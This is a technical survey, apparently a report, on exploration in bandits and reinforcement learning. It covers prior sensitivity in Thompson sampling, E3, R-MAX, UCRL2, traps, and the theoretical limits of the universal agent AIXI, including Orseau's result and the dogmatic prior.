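Agrawal and Goyal (2011), in *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem*, proved that the regret of Thompson sampling grows logarithmically, 78 years after the method was proposed. For two arms whose mean rewards differ by Δ, their bound after T rounds is of order (ln T)/Δ + 1/Δ³. Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012), in *Thompson Sampling*, proved that the method attains the Lai–Robbins rate exactly for arms whose rewards are either success or failure.

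### How far a bad prior hurts Thompson sampling

When the prior is right, Thompson sampling loses little by ignoring the length of the horizon. *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes* (Sellke and Valiant, 2026) proves that if the prior is correct and treats the arms as independent, Thompson sampling plays an arm other than the best one at most twice as often, on average, as any other policy, with or without discounting. An early version of the language model GPT-5.6 found the proof, which settled a conjecture from 2014.

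The factor of two comes from the probability of a mistake in a single round. If a new arm is best with probability p, an agent that sticks with the old arm makes a mistake with probability p. Thompson sampling picks the wrong arm with probability 2p(1 − p), which is just under 2p when p is small. The extra mistakes give the agent information that reduces later mistakes.

The theorem does not cover an agent whose prior is wrong. The seller with the pessimistic prior Beta(1, 10) draws a success rate above 0.6 with probability 0.4¹⁰, or about once in 9,500 customers. If 80% of customers would buy at the new price, the seller loses about 1,900 in expected revenue before the first trial. A sale then raises the chance of another trial to about one in 1,400 per customer, and a refusal lowers it to one in 24,000. The pessimistic prior permanently stops the Bayes-optimal seller from exploring, but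 here it only causes a long delay.

Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, worked out how much regret such delays can cause in a case with two arms and two hypotheses. If the prior gives the true hypothesis a small probability p, the worst-case regret after T rounds is of order √(T/p). If p is close to 1, it is of order √((1 − p)T). They also prove matching lower bounds. Lowering p from 0.01 to 0.0001 therefore multiplies the worst-case regret by ten.

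The example behind the lower bound for small p is nearly the same as the one at the start of the report. A familiar arm succeeds half the time under both hypotheses, so its results can't help the agent tell them apart. An unfamiliar arm succeeds with probability ½ + Δ under the true hypothesis and ½ − Δ under the false one. The agent needs on the order of 1/Δ² trials of the unfamiliar arm to learn the truth. Initially it tries this arm with probability p per round, so learning takes on the order of 1/(pΔ²) rounds. The loss is greatest when this time is about T, which makes Δ about 1/√(pT). The agent then loses Δ in most of the T rounds, for a total of about ΔT = √(T/p).

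With p = 1/T, this regret is proportional to T. So for any fixed number of rounds, some prior makes Thompson sampling fail almost completely, even though the same prior would do no lasting harm in a much longer run. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) makes the related point that the standard guarantees assume diffuse priors, which ensure that the agent explores each arm enough, and don't carry over to a prior that gives the best action very little chance of being the best.

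A prior can also lead to high regret without being pessimistic about any arm's mean. Honda and Takemura (2013), in *Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Gaussian Bandits Depends on Priors*, studied arms with normally distributed rewards whose mean and variance are both unknown. Thompson sampling's expected regret grows at the best possible logarithmic rate with a uniform prior on the variance, but at least as fast as some power of T with the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice that statisticians call non-informative.

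The trouble arises in rare runs where the better arm's first rewards are low and close together. Suppose the first two differ by 0.01 and average one unit below the other arm's known mean. Under the Jeffreys prior, the agent takes their closeness as strong evidence that the arm has very little noise, and hence that its mean really is that low. In each round, it then has only about a 1 in 160,000 chance of drawing a mean high enough to try the arm again. Uniform priors put more weight on large variances, so the agent stays unsure for longer. Honda and Takemura note that Thompson sampling with the Jeffreys prior does well in most runs, and that very large losses in a few runs account for the high average loss.

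Over short horizons, even a slightly wrong prior can matter. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a news site that can make only a few recommendations before a visitor leaves. The paper measures the error in the prior by ε, the largest difference between the true and assumed priors in the probability of any event. With mean rewards between 0 and 1 and a horizon of H steps, Thompson sampling with the assumed prior loses at most 2H²ε compared with using the true prior. At H = 10 and ε = 0.02, this bound is 4, out of a possible total reward of 10. The bound grows with the square of H because a wrong prior can change any of the H choices, and each changed choice can affect the rewards of all later steps. For problems with many more arms than steps, the paper constructs priors for which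 the loss is about H²ε/2. At H = 100, the same ε gives a bound of 400, which is more than the total reward available, so the bound is useful only for short tasks or small errors.

Spreading the prior too widely is a milder error. *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* (2026) reports that when rewards depend linearly on unknown parameters with a normal prior, a wider prior adds a one-off amount of regret from exploration. The later regret grows like √T at a rate that doesn't depend on the prior's width. *Thompson Sampling Algorithm for Stochastic Games* (2026) reports that in simulations with four families of prior, from normal to exponential, regret kept the same long-run scaling and varied more only in the early stages. The shape of a prior probably matters less than whether it gives the truth a reasonable weight.

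If the prior gives the truth no weight, more time may not help. In simulations in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2025), Thompson sampling lost a constant amount per round when its set of hypotheses excluded the truth. The 2026 paper of the same title classifies the possible outcomes with two arms. In the case it calls self-confirming, the agent's beliefs can end up at either of two points, and chance determines which.

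### From arms to states

In an MDP, trying an action once may require a long sequence of other actions. Suppose a chain has 20 steps and two actions in every state. One action leads a step further, the other leads back to the start, and the only reward is at the end. An agent that chooses at random completes the chain on about one attempt in 2²⁰ (1,048,576) and needs about 2.1 million actions on average. Each step added to the chain roughly doubles that average. ε-greedy does no better until it finds the reward, because before then it has no reason to prefer either action.

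In 1998, Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published the first algorithm with a guarantee against this. The algorithm, E3 ("Explicit Explore or Exploit"), divides the states into known ones, where the agent has tried every action often enough to predict its effects, and unknown ones. In an unknown state, it takes the action it has tried least often there. In a known state, it uses its model to compute two plans. One collects as much reward as possible within the known states. The other maximises the chance of reaching an unknown state within a given number of steps, by treating unknown states as the only source of reward.

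Kearns and Singh proved that at least one of the two plans is always good. If the best plan within the known part falls well short of the true optimum, the optimal policy must collect the missing reward somewhere else. So it must have a reasonable chance of leaving the known part, and the exploring plan has at least as good a chance. Each visit to an unknown state brings that state closer to being known, and there are finitely many states, so the agent can't keep exploring for long.

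The resulting guarantee compares the agent with the best policy among those that come close to their long-run average reward within T steps. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's average reward is within ε of that policy's after a number of steps polynomial in the number of states, T, 1/ε and 1/δ. Because the bound is polynomial, it rules out the doubling seen in the chain.

R-MAX, which Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2002, achieves the same with one plan. The agent initially assumes that every action in every state leads to the maximum reward forever. Once it has tried an action in a state often enough, it replaces that assumption with what it has observed. It always follows the best plan under its current model. If that plan uses only actions it has tried often enough, the model is accurate for them and the agent earns nearly as much as possible. Otherwise, the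 agent learns about actions it has tried less often.

Given that the chain's actions have deterministic effects, an R-MAX agent needs to try each action only once in each state. Every walk from the start ends either at the reward or with a wrong action the agent hasn't tried before. In the worst case, the agent makes one mistake in each of the 20 states, which takes 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 steps, and then walks to the end in 20 more, for a total of 230 steps, compared with 2.1 million for random play.

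In 2010 Thomas Jaksch, Ronald Ortner and Peter Auer extended the idea of UCB1 to MDPs. Their algorithm, UCRL2, keeps a confidence range for every reward and transition probability instead of a sharp division between known and unknown. It finds the MDP within these ranges that permits the highest average reward and follows the best policy for that MDP. It updates the ranges and plans again when the number of times it has taken some action in some state has doubled. An action the agent has never tried has the widest range, so the chosen MDP makes it look as good as possible.

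The regret bound depends on the diameter D of the MDP. To find D, take the fastest policy for getting from one state to another, measured by the expected number of steps, and then take the largest such number over all pairs of states. With S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the regret of UCRL2 after T steps is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

**34·D·S·√(A·T·ln(T/δ)).**

Jaksch and colleagues also proved that for any algorithm there is an MDP in which its regret is at least about √(DSAT), so some dependence on the diameter is unavoidable.

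These guarantees show how the difficulty grows with the size of the problem, but they predict it poorly for small problems. The 20-step chain has 21 states and a diameter of 20. With δ = 0.05, the UCRL2 bound drops below the largest possible regret only after about ten billion steps, far more than random play needs to find the reward. For a 60-step chain, the bound takes about a trillion steps to drop below that level, while random play needs more than two quintillion steps to find the reward.

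### Initial values in Q-learning

Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning in 1989. Unlike the algorithms above, it doesn't build a model of the environment to plan with. It stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. After each step, it moves the estimate a fraction α of the way towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′. The initial estimates act much like a prior.

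Suppose a greedy Q-learning agent has one state and two options. The familiar option gives a reward of 0.5 at every step and the other gives 1. The discount factor γ is 0.9, the learning rate α is 0.1, and the agent happens to take the familiar option first.

- If both estimates start at 0, the familiar option's estimate rises to 0.05. The other stays at 0, so the agent never tries it.
- If both start at 10, the highest value possible here, the familiar option's estimate moves towards 0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.5 and falls to 9.95. The agent tries the other option, whose estimate stays at 10, and keeps it.

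The agent switches away from the familiar option only if its starting estimate is above that option's true value, 5. A starting estimate of 4 rises to 4.01, so the agent stays with the familiar option, while a starting estimate of 6 falls to 5.99, so the agent switches.

An initial value of zero can be optimistic or pessimistic, depending on how the designer defines the rewards. If a robot gets 1 at a goal and 0 elsewhere, zero is the lowest possible value. If it instead gets −1 for every step until it reaches the goal, zero is higher than any value it can achieve, so each action it tries looks worse than the ones it hasn't tried. In 1993 Sven Koenig and Reid Simmons showed that this choice of rewards alone can reduce the time needed to first reach a goal from exponential in the number of states to polynomial.

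High initial values do not fully solve the problem when rewards are random. An unlucky run can lower the estimate of the best action below that of a worse one, and a greedy agent may then never correct the estimate, just as Rothschild's seller may never return to the better price. Chi Jin, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu, Sébastien Bubeck and Michael Jordan (2018) therefore combined high initial values with a bonus that shrinks as visits accumulate. For tasks divided into episodes of H steps, they proved a regret bound of order √(H⁴SAT), up to logarithmic factors.

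High initial values are harder to maintain with neural networks. Tabish Rashid and colleagues (2020) point out in *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* that the usual ways of initialising a network give values near zero, which is pessimistic whenever rewards can't be negative. Initialising the network to give high values doesn't help for long, because training on the states the agent visits also changes the values of those it hasn't visited. Many deep learning agents get an extra reward for entering rarely visited states, but they receive it only after getting there, so an action they have never tried can still look worthless.

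Their method, OPIQ, keeps the pessimistic network and adds the optimism separately:

**Q⁺(s, a) = Q(s, a) + C/(N(s, a) + 1)^M**

N(s, a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s, and C and M are positive constants. An untried action gets the full bonus C, and with M = 2 the bonus falls to C/4 after one trial and C/9 after two. The agent uses Q⁺ both to choose actions and to compute learning targets, so the bonus for an untried action also raises the values of the states that lead to it. Rashid and colleagues proved that the method is efficient when a table replaces the network. On hard exploration tasks, the network version did better than agents that relied on extra rewards for novelty.

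### When a mistake can't be undone

All of these guarantees depend on the agent being able to recover from a bad action. In a bandit, a bad choice has no effect on later rewards. In the chain, a wrong action leads back to the start, and in episodic tasks the environment resets after H steps. UCRL2 requires a finite diameter, meaning the agent can get from any state to any other. The average-reward guarantees for E3 and R-MAX are meaningful only if the best long-run average reward is the same from every state.

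A trap breaks this assumption. Suppose one action leads to hell, a state where the reward is 0 forever, and the agent could otherwise earn μ\* per step.

| Guarantee | How it excludes or limits traps | With a trap |
|---|---|---|
| UCB1: logarithmic regret | Choices don't change the arms | If one arm leads to hell, the agent plays it within the first K rounds and loses μ\* per step from then on |
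| E3 and R-MAX: near-optimal average reward | The same average is attainable from every state | No useful guarantee, since the average attainable from hell is 0 |
| R-MAX with discounting: few poor steps | No such condition | The bound holds but compares the agent only with the best policy from its current state |
| UCRL2: regret of order DS√(AT) | The diameter is finite | D is infinite, and so is the bound |
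| Episodic Q-learning: regret of order √(H⁴SAT) | A reset after every H steps | The bound holds, and each visit to hell costs at most one episode's reward |

The guarantee for R-MAX with discounting needs no assumption about traps. Alexander Strehl, Lihong Li and Michael Littman showed in 2009 that the agent's policy is more than ε worse than optimal on at most order S²A/(ε³(1 − γ)⁶) steps, up to logarithmic factors. However, "optimal" here means the best the agent can still do from its current state. In hell every policy is worth 0, so an agent there acts optimally at every step and satisfies the guarantee. The version of E3 for discounted rewards has the same limitation, since it guarantees a near-optimal policy only from the state in which the algorithm halts.

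A trap that is hard but possible to escape has a milder effect. If each attempt succeeds with probability one in a million, the diameter is at least a million, so the UCRL2 bound is finite but very large.

No algorithm can have a useful regret bound if environments may contain permanent traps. For example, suppose pressing a button fixes the reward forever, at 1 in one environment and at 0 in another, while an agent that doesn't press it gets 0.5 per step. The agent loses 0.5 per step in the first environment if it never presses the button, and 0.5 per step in the second if it does. Deciding by coin toss gives an expected loss of 0.25 per step in each, so regret grows linearly in at least one environment whatever the agent does.

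Optimism is especially dangerous here, because the agent rates every action highly until it has tried it. In a version of the 20-step chain where every wrong action leads to hell and a coin toss for each state decides in advance which action is right, an R-MAX agent reaches the end with a probability of one in 2²⁰, the same as an agent that plays at random. No agent can do better without prior information, because a single wrong guess traps it in hell.

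A Bayes-optimal agent takes this danger into account. In the first section, an agent with a known option worth s per step could return to it after a failed trial, and a trial was worthwhile when p > s(1 − γ)/(1 − γs). If the agent can't return, trying is worth p/(1 − γ) and staying is worth s/(1 − γ), so the condition becomes p > s, and a higher γ no longer lowers the threshold. With s = 0.5 and γ = 0.999, an untried option is worth trying if its chance of being good is above about 0.1% when the agent can return, or above 50% when it can't.

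## 2000 to 2011: the universal agent AIXI and the discovery that it under-explores

The guarantees for bandits and MDPs are useful only to a designer who already knows that the environment is one of these. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter dropped this requirement with AIXI, an agent that is Bayes-optimal under a prior that gives some probability to every computable environment. Whether AIXI would eventually act as well as possible in all of them remained an open question for ten years. It does not, because it can stop exploring too early.

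### A prior over all programs

*Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) traces AIXI's prior to Ray Solomonoff, who worked out a general theory of prediction in 1964 and 1978. Suppose someone watches a sequence of bits and has to predict the next one. Solomonoff's hypotheses are all the programs that could be printing the sequence on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. A program of L bits gets the weight 2^−L, which is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin L times. The probability of a string x is then the total weight of the programs whose output starts with x:

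**M(x) = Σ 2^−|p|**

where |p| is the length of program p. The shortest of these programs contributes the most. Its length is, roughly, the Kolmogorov complexity K(x), so M(x) is roughly 2^−K(x). A million alternating zeros and ones have a high probability for their length, because a short program prints them. A typical record of a million coin tosses has a tiny one, because no program much shorter than the record itself can reproduce it.

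If a 1,000-bit program generates the sequence and the predictor always bets on the bit with more of the remaining weight behind it, every wrong bet eliminates at least half of that weight. The total starts at 1 or less and can't fall below 2^−1000, the weight of the true program, so the predictor makes at most 1,000 errors, even in an infinite sequence. If the sequence is noisy, even a predictor that knows the true probabilities makes errors. Hutter proved in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* that the expected number of extra errors Solomonoff's method makes grows no faster than the square root of the number this informed predictor is expected to make.

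A program's length depends on the machine that runs it, much as it depends on the programming language, so choosing a machine means choosing a prior. However, any universal machine can run an interpreter for any other. If the interpreter takes 500 bits, the 1,000-bit program becomes one of at most 1,500 bits, and the limit on errors rises from 1,000 to 1,500. The increase is the same 500 for every sequence, a result known as the invariance theorem. Leike points out that this constant can be large enough to make the limit useless over any realistic period, but that prediction succeeds in the long run even with a terrible choice of machine.

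### From prediction to action

AIXI needs hypotheses about how the world responds to actions. An environment ν gives a probability to each sequence of percepts e₁…eₜ (observations with their rewards) for each sequence of actions a₁…aₜ. AIXI's beliefs are a weighted mixture of all of them:

**ξ(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ), with w(ν) = 2^−K(ν)**

K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that computes ν, so an environment with a 10-bit program starts with 1,024 times the weight of one with a 20-bit program. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes AIXI as learning by eliminating programs that no longer fit the history.

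To choose an action, AIXI computes

**aₜ = arg max Σ max Σ … (γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + …) · ξ(eₜeₜ₊₁… | history, aₜaₜ₊₁…)**

Each "max" runs over the possible actions at one step, and each Σ over the percepts that could follow. The discount weights γₜ, γₜ₊₁ and so on are powers of γ under ordinary discounting. For each action it could take now, AIXI averages over what might happen next, assuming that it will then take the best action given what has happened, and so on into the future. The formula therefore already includes the value of information, as it does for any Bayes-optimal agent.

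Nobody can run AIXI, because no program can compute K. Hutter offered AIXI as a definition of ideal behaviour. The abstract of his *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* calls the theory "parameterless" and refers to strong arguments that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". In December of the same year, *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (Hutter, 2000) went further. According to its abstract, it gives strong arguments that AIXI behaves optimally in any computable environment.

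### What Hutter proved

The later proofs were more limited. From here on, values are multiplied by 1 − γ, so a constant reward of 0.5 has a value of 0.5 and every value lies between 0 and 1.

Hutter, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, showed first that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. A policy's value under the mixture is the weighted average of its values in the individual environments, and AIXI has the highest possible average. A policy that did better than AIXI in one environment and no worse in the rest would have a higher average, which is impossible.

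Hutter also proved a stronger version, balanced Pareto optimality, which limits how much a rival can gain in some environments by losing a little in others. If the rival loses value in only one environment, its gain in another is at most that loss times the ratio of the first environment's weight to the second's. This limit is strict for gains in simple environments and very loose for gains in complex ones. A rival that loses 0.001 in a 10-bit environment could gain up to 1,024 times as much in a 20-bit one, which is more than the whole range of values. So the theorem doesn't rule out AIXI getting almost no value in the more complex environment while the rival gets almost the maximum.

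The result closest to a guarantee of learning concerns self-optimising policies, whose value approaches the optimum in every environment of some class. Hutter proved that if a class allows any such policy, the Bayes-optimal policy for a prior over that class is self-optimising too. The core of the proof is one inequality. Call the difference between the best possible value and a policy's value its shortfall. Then

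**w(μ) · (Bayes-optimal policy's shortfall in μ) ≤ Σ w(ν) · (other policy's shortfall in ν)**

where μ is the true environment. The Bayes-optimal policy has the smallest average shortfall, and the left-hand side is only one term of that average. If the other policy's shortfall vanishes everywhere, the right-hand side goes to zero. Hutter also showed that the posterior weight of the true environment doesn't fade away over time, so the shortfall on the left has to vanish as well.

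The theorem applies to ergodic MDPs, in which some policy visits every state infinitely often, provided that the agent's effective horizon keeps growing. Discount weights of 1/k² at step k meet this condition, so the agent could eventually spend a long time testing everything and still use only a negligible part of its horizon. Ordinary discounting by powers of γ doesn't make the horizon grow. At γ = 0.9 the horizon is always about ten steps, so a ten-step test takes up as much of it late in the agent's life as at the start. This is consistent with Rothschild's result, since a bandit is an ergodic MDP with a single state.

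For the class of all computable environments, only on-policy convergence remains. In Leike's general form, whatever policy π an agent follows, the value it expects from π approaches π's value in the true environment. Once the policy is fixed, the history is a sequence to predict, so Solomonoff's results apply.

They don't carry over to actions that the agent never takes. The history leaves the relative weights of the hypotheses about such actions unchanged, as with the untested option in the first section. This is also why the invariance theorem has no counterpart for AIXI. A bad choice of machine causes a predictor to make a limited number of extra errors, but it can reduce AIXI's reward at every step. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, used this gap to construct the dogmatic prior.

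### Why AIXI stops exploring

AIXI can fail even without a bad machine. In a 2004 book, Hutter conjectured that AIXI would act optimally on average in the long run in every computable environment. In 2010, Laurent Orseau proved this false for AIXI and for every other Bayesian agent whose prior covers all these environments.

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) give a small example of how an optimal agent stops exploring. A safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A risky action gives 0 until some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The agent's prior assigns a probability of 1/2 to the change never happening and 1/[2(i + 1)(i + 2)] to it happening at step i, for i = 0, 1, 2, …. The discount factor is 0.9.

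At step 0, the risky action already pays with probability 1/4. An agent that tests it once, and returns to the safe action if the test fails, can expect

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875,

compared with 0.5 for an agent that never tests. So the Bayes-optimal agent has to explore at some point.

Suppose instead that the agent tests the risky action at step 100 and gets 0. This rules out every i up to 100. The probability of "never" rises to 102/103, which leaves 1/103 for all later steps together. If the change never comes, another test lowers the value to at most 0.45. If it does come, the value is at most 1. A further test at any later time is therefore worth at most

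102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 × 1 ≈ 0.455,

which is less than the safe 0.5. The agent never tests again. If the change happens at step 101, one step after the failed test, the agent goes on collecting 0.5 per step forever when it could have 1.

A failed test can end exploration long before step 100. After a failure at step k, the probability that the risky action will ever give a reward is 1/(k + 3). For a known option worth 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the trial threshold from the first section is 1/11, so any failure at step 8 or later ends exploration for good. At γ = 0.99 the threshold is 1/101, and any failure at step 98 or later does the same.

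This agent's prior happens to favour "never", but Orseau's proof works for any prior that gives every computable environment a positive weight, however small. In Leike's version, the agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0.5 per step, or go on an expedition that gives a reward of 0 per step and ends where it started. An expedition that begins at step t lasts until only 1/t of the agent's discounted future is left, so later expeditions are longer. At γ = 0.9, an expedition lasts 44 steps if it begins at t = 100 and 88 steps if it begins at t = 10,000.

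1. Suppose AIXI sets out infinitely often. When it leaves at step t, the true value of its policy is at most 1/t, which shrinks towards zero.
2. By on-policy convergence, AIXI's own estimate of that value also shrinks towards zero at these moments.
3. AIXI could always stay put instead. In this environment that is worth 0.5. The environment is deterministic and predicts every percept correctly, so its weight never drops below its prior weight w. By AIXI's own estimate, staying is therefore worth at least 0.5w.
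4. AIXI chooses the option with the highest estimate, so that estimate can't fall below 0.5w. This contradicts step 2, and AIXI must at some point make its last expedition.

A second environment, also computable, is identical up to this point, but in it the exploring action afterwards pays 1 at every step. AIXI sees the same history in both environments, so it doesn't explore in either, and in the second it receives half the reward it could have had at every step from then on. Orseau called this the "good enough effect", in which the agent decides that its present strategy is good enough and that exploring further isn't worth the expected loss of reward.

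Rothschild's seller keeps the worse price only after an unlucky run of customers, but here both environments are deterministic and AIXI is certain to fail in the second. A more patient agent would also fail, because the expeditions are as long as its horizon requires. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, note that a Bayesian agent can miss the optimum even with finitely many deterministic environments, all with positive weight. The agent at the start of this report, with p = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, considers only two environments.

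### Strong and weak asymptotic optimality

Orseau's result raised the question of whether any agent could do better. To answer it, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) defined two standards in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*. Let V\* be the best value attainable from the present history and V the value of the agent's policy, both in the true environment.

- **Strong asymptotic optimality:** V\* − V goes to zero in every environment of the class.
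- **Weak asymptotic optimality:** the average of V\* − V over all steps so far goes to zero in every environment of the class.

Suppose an agent plays the better of two arms, with success rates of 2/3 and 1/3, except at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, when it checks the other one. It makes only ten checks in the first thousand steps, and their share of all steps keeps falling toward zero, so in this bandit it meets the weak standard. It doesn't meet the strong one, because at γ = 0.9 its value is at least 0.033 below the optimum at every check, and the checks never end. AIXI fails even the weak standard, because in Orseau's second environment its value is 0.5 below the optimum at every step after the last expedition.

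Both standards are lenient about traps, because V\* is the best the agent can still do. An agent in hell therefore counts as optimal, as it does under the discounted guarantee for R-MAX. Lattimore and Hutter considered this leniency unavoidable for learning in environments with traps.

Their impossibility theorem concerns the class of all deterministic computable environments. It covers only deterministic policies, because they define a policy as a function from histories to actions. The discount function must be computable, as all the usual ones are.

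| Discounting | Policies considered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any computable discount function | All deterministic policies, computable or not | None is strongly optimal |
| Any computable discount function | Computable deterministic policies | None is weakly optimal |
| Weight 1/[k(k + 1)] at step k | All deterministic policies, computable or not | None is weakly optimal |

An example with γ = 0.9 illustrates the proof for the strong standard. In one environment, "up" pays 0.5 and "down" pays 0. Three downs in a row reduce the agent's value from 0.5 to at most 0.365, so a strongly optimal agent can do this only finitely often. Let T be a time after which it never does so. A second environment is identical until T, but from then on the third consecutive "down" pays 1, and so does every "down" after it. Always choosing "down" is then worth 0.81, but the agent gets at most 0.5 because it never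 chooses "down" three times in a row after T and so never receives the higher reward.

A computable policy fails the weak standard for a simpler reason. An environment can run the policy's program and give a reward of 0 whenever the agent takes the action the program outputs, and 1 otherwise. Such an environment is about as complex as the policy, and Lattimore and Hutter doubt that the real world is adversarial in this way.

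The last row of the table is more surprising. With those weights, an agent's horizon grows in proportion to its age, so at step 1,000, half of its discounted future lies beyond step 2,000. Reaching the best reward can require a thousand consecutive unattractive actions at that age, and a million at step one million. Finding the reward repeatedly takes a fixed fraction of the agent's life, so the losses don't average out. The losses can average out with ordinary discounting, where the horizon stays fixed. For that case, Lattimore and Hutter constructed an incomputable agent that explores at random in increasingly rare and long bursts and is weakly optimal with probability 1.

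An agent can also get around the strong result by choosing randomly. When a deterministic agent is about to explore, it is certain to do so, which lowers its value. A randomising agent can explore infinitely often even as its probability of exploring goes to zero, as ε-greedy does when ε falls in proportion to 1/n. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) used this in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* to build Inq, an agent that meets the strong standard when its horizon is bounded.

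A weakly optimal agent can succeed throughout a class in which AIXI fails without contradicting Hutter's theorem on self-optimising policies. Lattimore and Hutter explain that a self-optimising policy has to approach the optimum after any history, including one that another agent produced. Their exploring agent does well only on histories in which it has chosen the actions itself, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Leike adds that a Bayes-optimal agent would act almost optimally if it took over after a policy that had explored enough. But AIXI has to learn from the history that its own choices produce, and once it stops exploring, that history provides no new information about the actions it has given up.

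## 2015: the dogmatic prior

Orseau's proof leaves open how much AIXI explores before it stops. At the Conference on Learning Theory in Paris in July 2015, Leike and Hutter showed that it may not explore at all. For any computable policy, even a bad one, there is a universal prior that makes AIXI follow it. Under this prior, AIXI expects every departure from the policy to end in hell, the trap where the reward is 0 forever. The prior still gives positive weight to every environment in AIXI's class, including the true one. Leike and Hutter describe their results as "entirely negative" in the abstract.

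### The theorem and its proof

Values again lie between 0 and 1. According to the theorem, for any computable policy π, any universal mixture ξ and any small positive number ε, there is another universal mixture ξ′ with the following property. If the agent has followed π so far, and the value of continuing with π under ξ is above ε, then π's next action is the only optimal one under ξ′.

The proof constructs ξ′ and then compares obeying π with deviating from it.

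1. Define an environment ν that produces observations and rewards with the same probabilities as ξ for as long as the agent does what π would do. At the first other action, the reward drops to 0 and stays there. A program can compute π and can approximate ξ ever more closely from below, so it can approximate ν in the same way. AIXI's class requires no more than this, so ν belongs to it.
2. Mix the two environments: **ξ′ = ½·ν + (ε/2)·ξ**. The second term gives every environment in the class a positive weight, so ξ′ is universal. The weights add up to less than 1, which the definition of a universal prior allows.
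3. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ assign the same probability to everything it sees, so no observation changes their relative weights. The posterior weight of ν stays at ½/(½ + ε/2) = **1/(1 + ε)**, and that of ξ stays at ε/(1 + ε).
4. Both environments predict the same rewards for an agent that keeps following π. The value of obeying under ξ′ is therefore the same as under ξ, which is above ε by assumption.
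5. An agent that deviates gets 0 if ν is true and at most 1 otherwise. The value of deviating is therefore at most **ε/(1 + ε)**, which is below ε.

The Bayes-optimal agent therefore obeys. Leike and Hutter call ξ′ the dogmatic prior because the agent conforms to π as if to an ideology.

AIXI forecasts the results of its own actions well throughout, and by on-policy convergence it learns the true value of π. Its only error concerns actions it doesn't take. A single positive reward after a deviation from π would refute ν, since ν gives that event a probability of zero, but the agent never observes such a reward because it never deviates.

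The proof relies on ξ being one of the environments in the class, which is true for AIXI but not for every Bayesian agent. Leike later adapted the argument to classes that don't contain their own mixture. Each environment gets a twin that behaves identically while the agent follows π but sends it to hell after any deviation, and the new prior gives the twin much more weight than the original environment. This version applies to Bayesian agents other than AIXI, provided the class contains the twins.

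### A bandit with two arms

Suppose one arm gives a reward of 0.3 at every step and another gives 0.9. The policy π always pulls the first arm, the agent already knows that arm's reward, and ε = 0.1. The agent then assigns probability 0.909 to the environment that punishes deviation from π and 0.091 to ξ.

Staying is worth 0.3. Pulling the second arm would be worth only 0.091 even if ξ predicted the maximum reward of 1 from it, and 0.082 if ξ correctly predicted 0.9. The agent therefore stays, keeps its beliefs and gets 0.3 per step forever, which is 600 less every thousand steps than the second arm would give.

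The threat of hell is stronger here than it needs to be. If ξ correctly predicts that the second arm pays 0.9, any probability of hell above two thirds keeps the agent on the first arm. The prior can be less dogmatic when the agent is already doing better. If the first arm paid 0.8 instead of 0.3, any probability above one ninth would be enough.

*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of agents modelled on AIXI, tested this in a small grid world. The agent starts in a corner, where it loses 1 unit of reward for each step it waits. Its prior makes it very likely that the neighbouring squares are traps, where it would lose 5 units per step forever. The grid has no traps and does contain a source of reward, but the agent stays in the corner for the whole simulation. If it expected to gain 10 units per step when there was no trap, a 74% probability of a trap would be enough to keep it there.

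### Why patience does not help

Patience lowers the threshold for a trial only if the agent can go back after a failure. If every failure leads to hell, an option is worth trying only when its chance of being good, p, exceeds the known reward per step, s. This holds for any discount factor, because a longer future increases the gain from success and the loss from being stuck in hell in the same proportion.

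Most real choices probably fall between these two cases. Let p be the probability that the option is good, q the probability that it is bad but harmless, so that the agent loses one step's reward and returns, and h the probability that it is a trap. With values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the agent should try the option when

**p + qγs > s.**

For a known option worth 0.5, the smallest p that justifies a trial is as follows:

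| Discount factor | No chance of a trap | 1% chance of a trap | Every failure is a trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.091 | 0.099 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.020 | 0.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.0010 | 0.011 | 0.5 |
| Limit as γ approaches 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.5 |

A 1% chance of a trap hardly matters to an impatient agent, but it raises a very patient agent's threshold from almost nothing to about 1%. In the limit of infinite patience, harmless failures no longer affect the decision and the condition becomes p/(p + h) > s, so only the odds of success against the trap matter. The dogmatic prior sets those odds at no more than ε to 1. With ε = 0.1, p/(p + h) is at most 0.091, which is below 0.3 however patient the agent is.

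### The indifference prior

Leike and Hutter also constructed a prior under which AIXI has no preferences. It applies to an agent with a finite lifetime, which ignores everything after step m. Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1. Every program for the new universal machine starts with a key of m random bits, one for each step. When a step's bit is 1, the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one before passing it to the environment.

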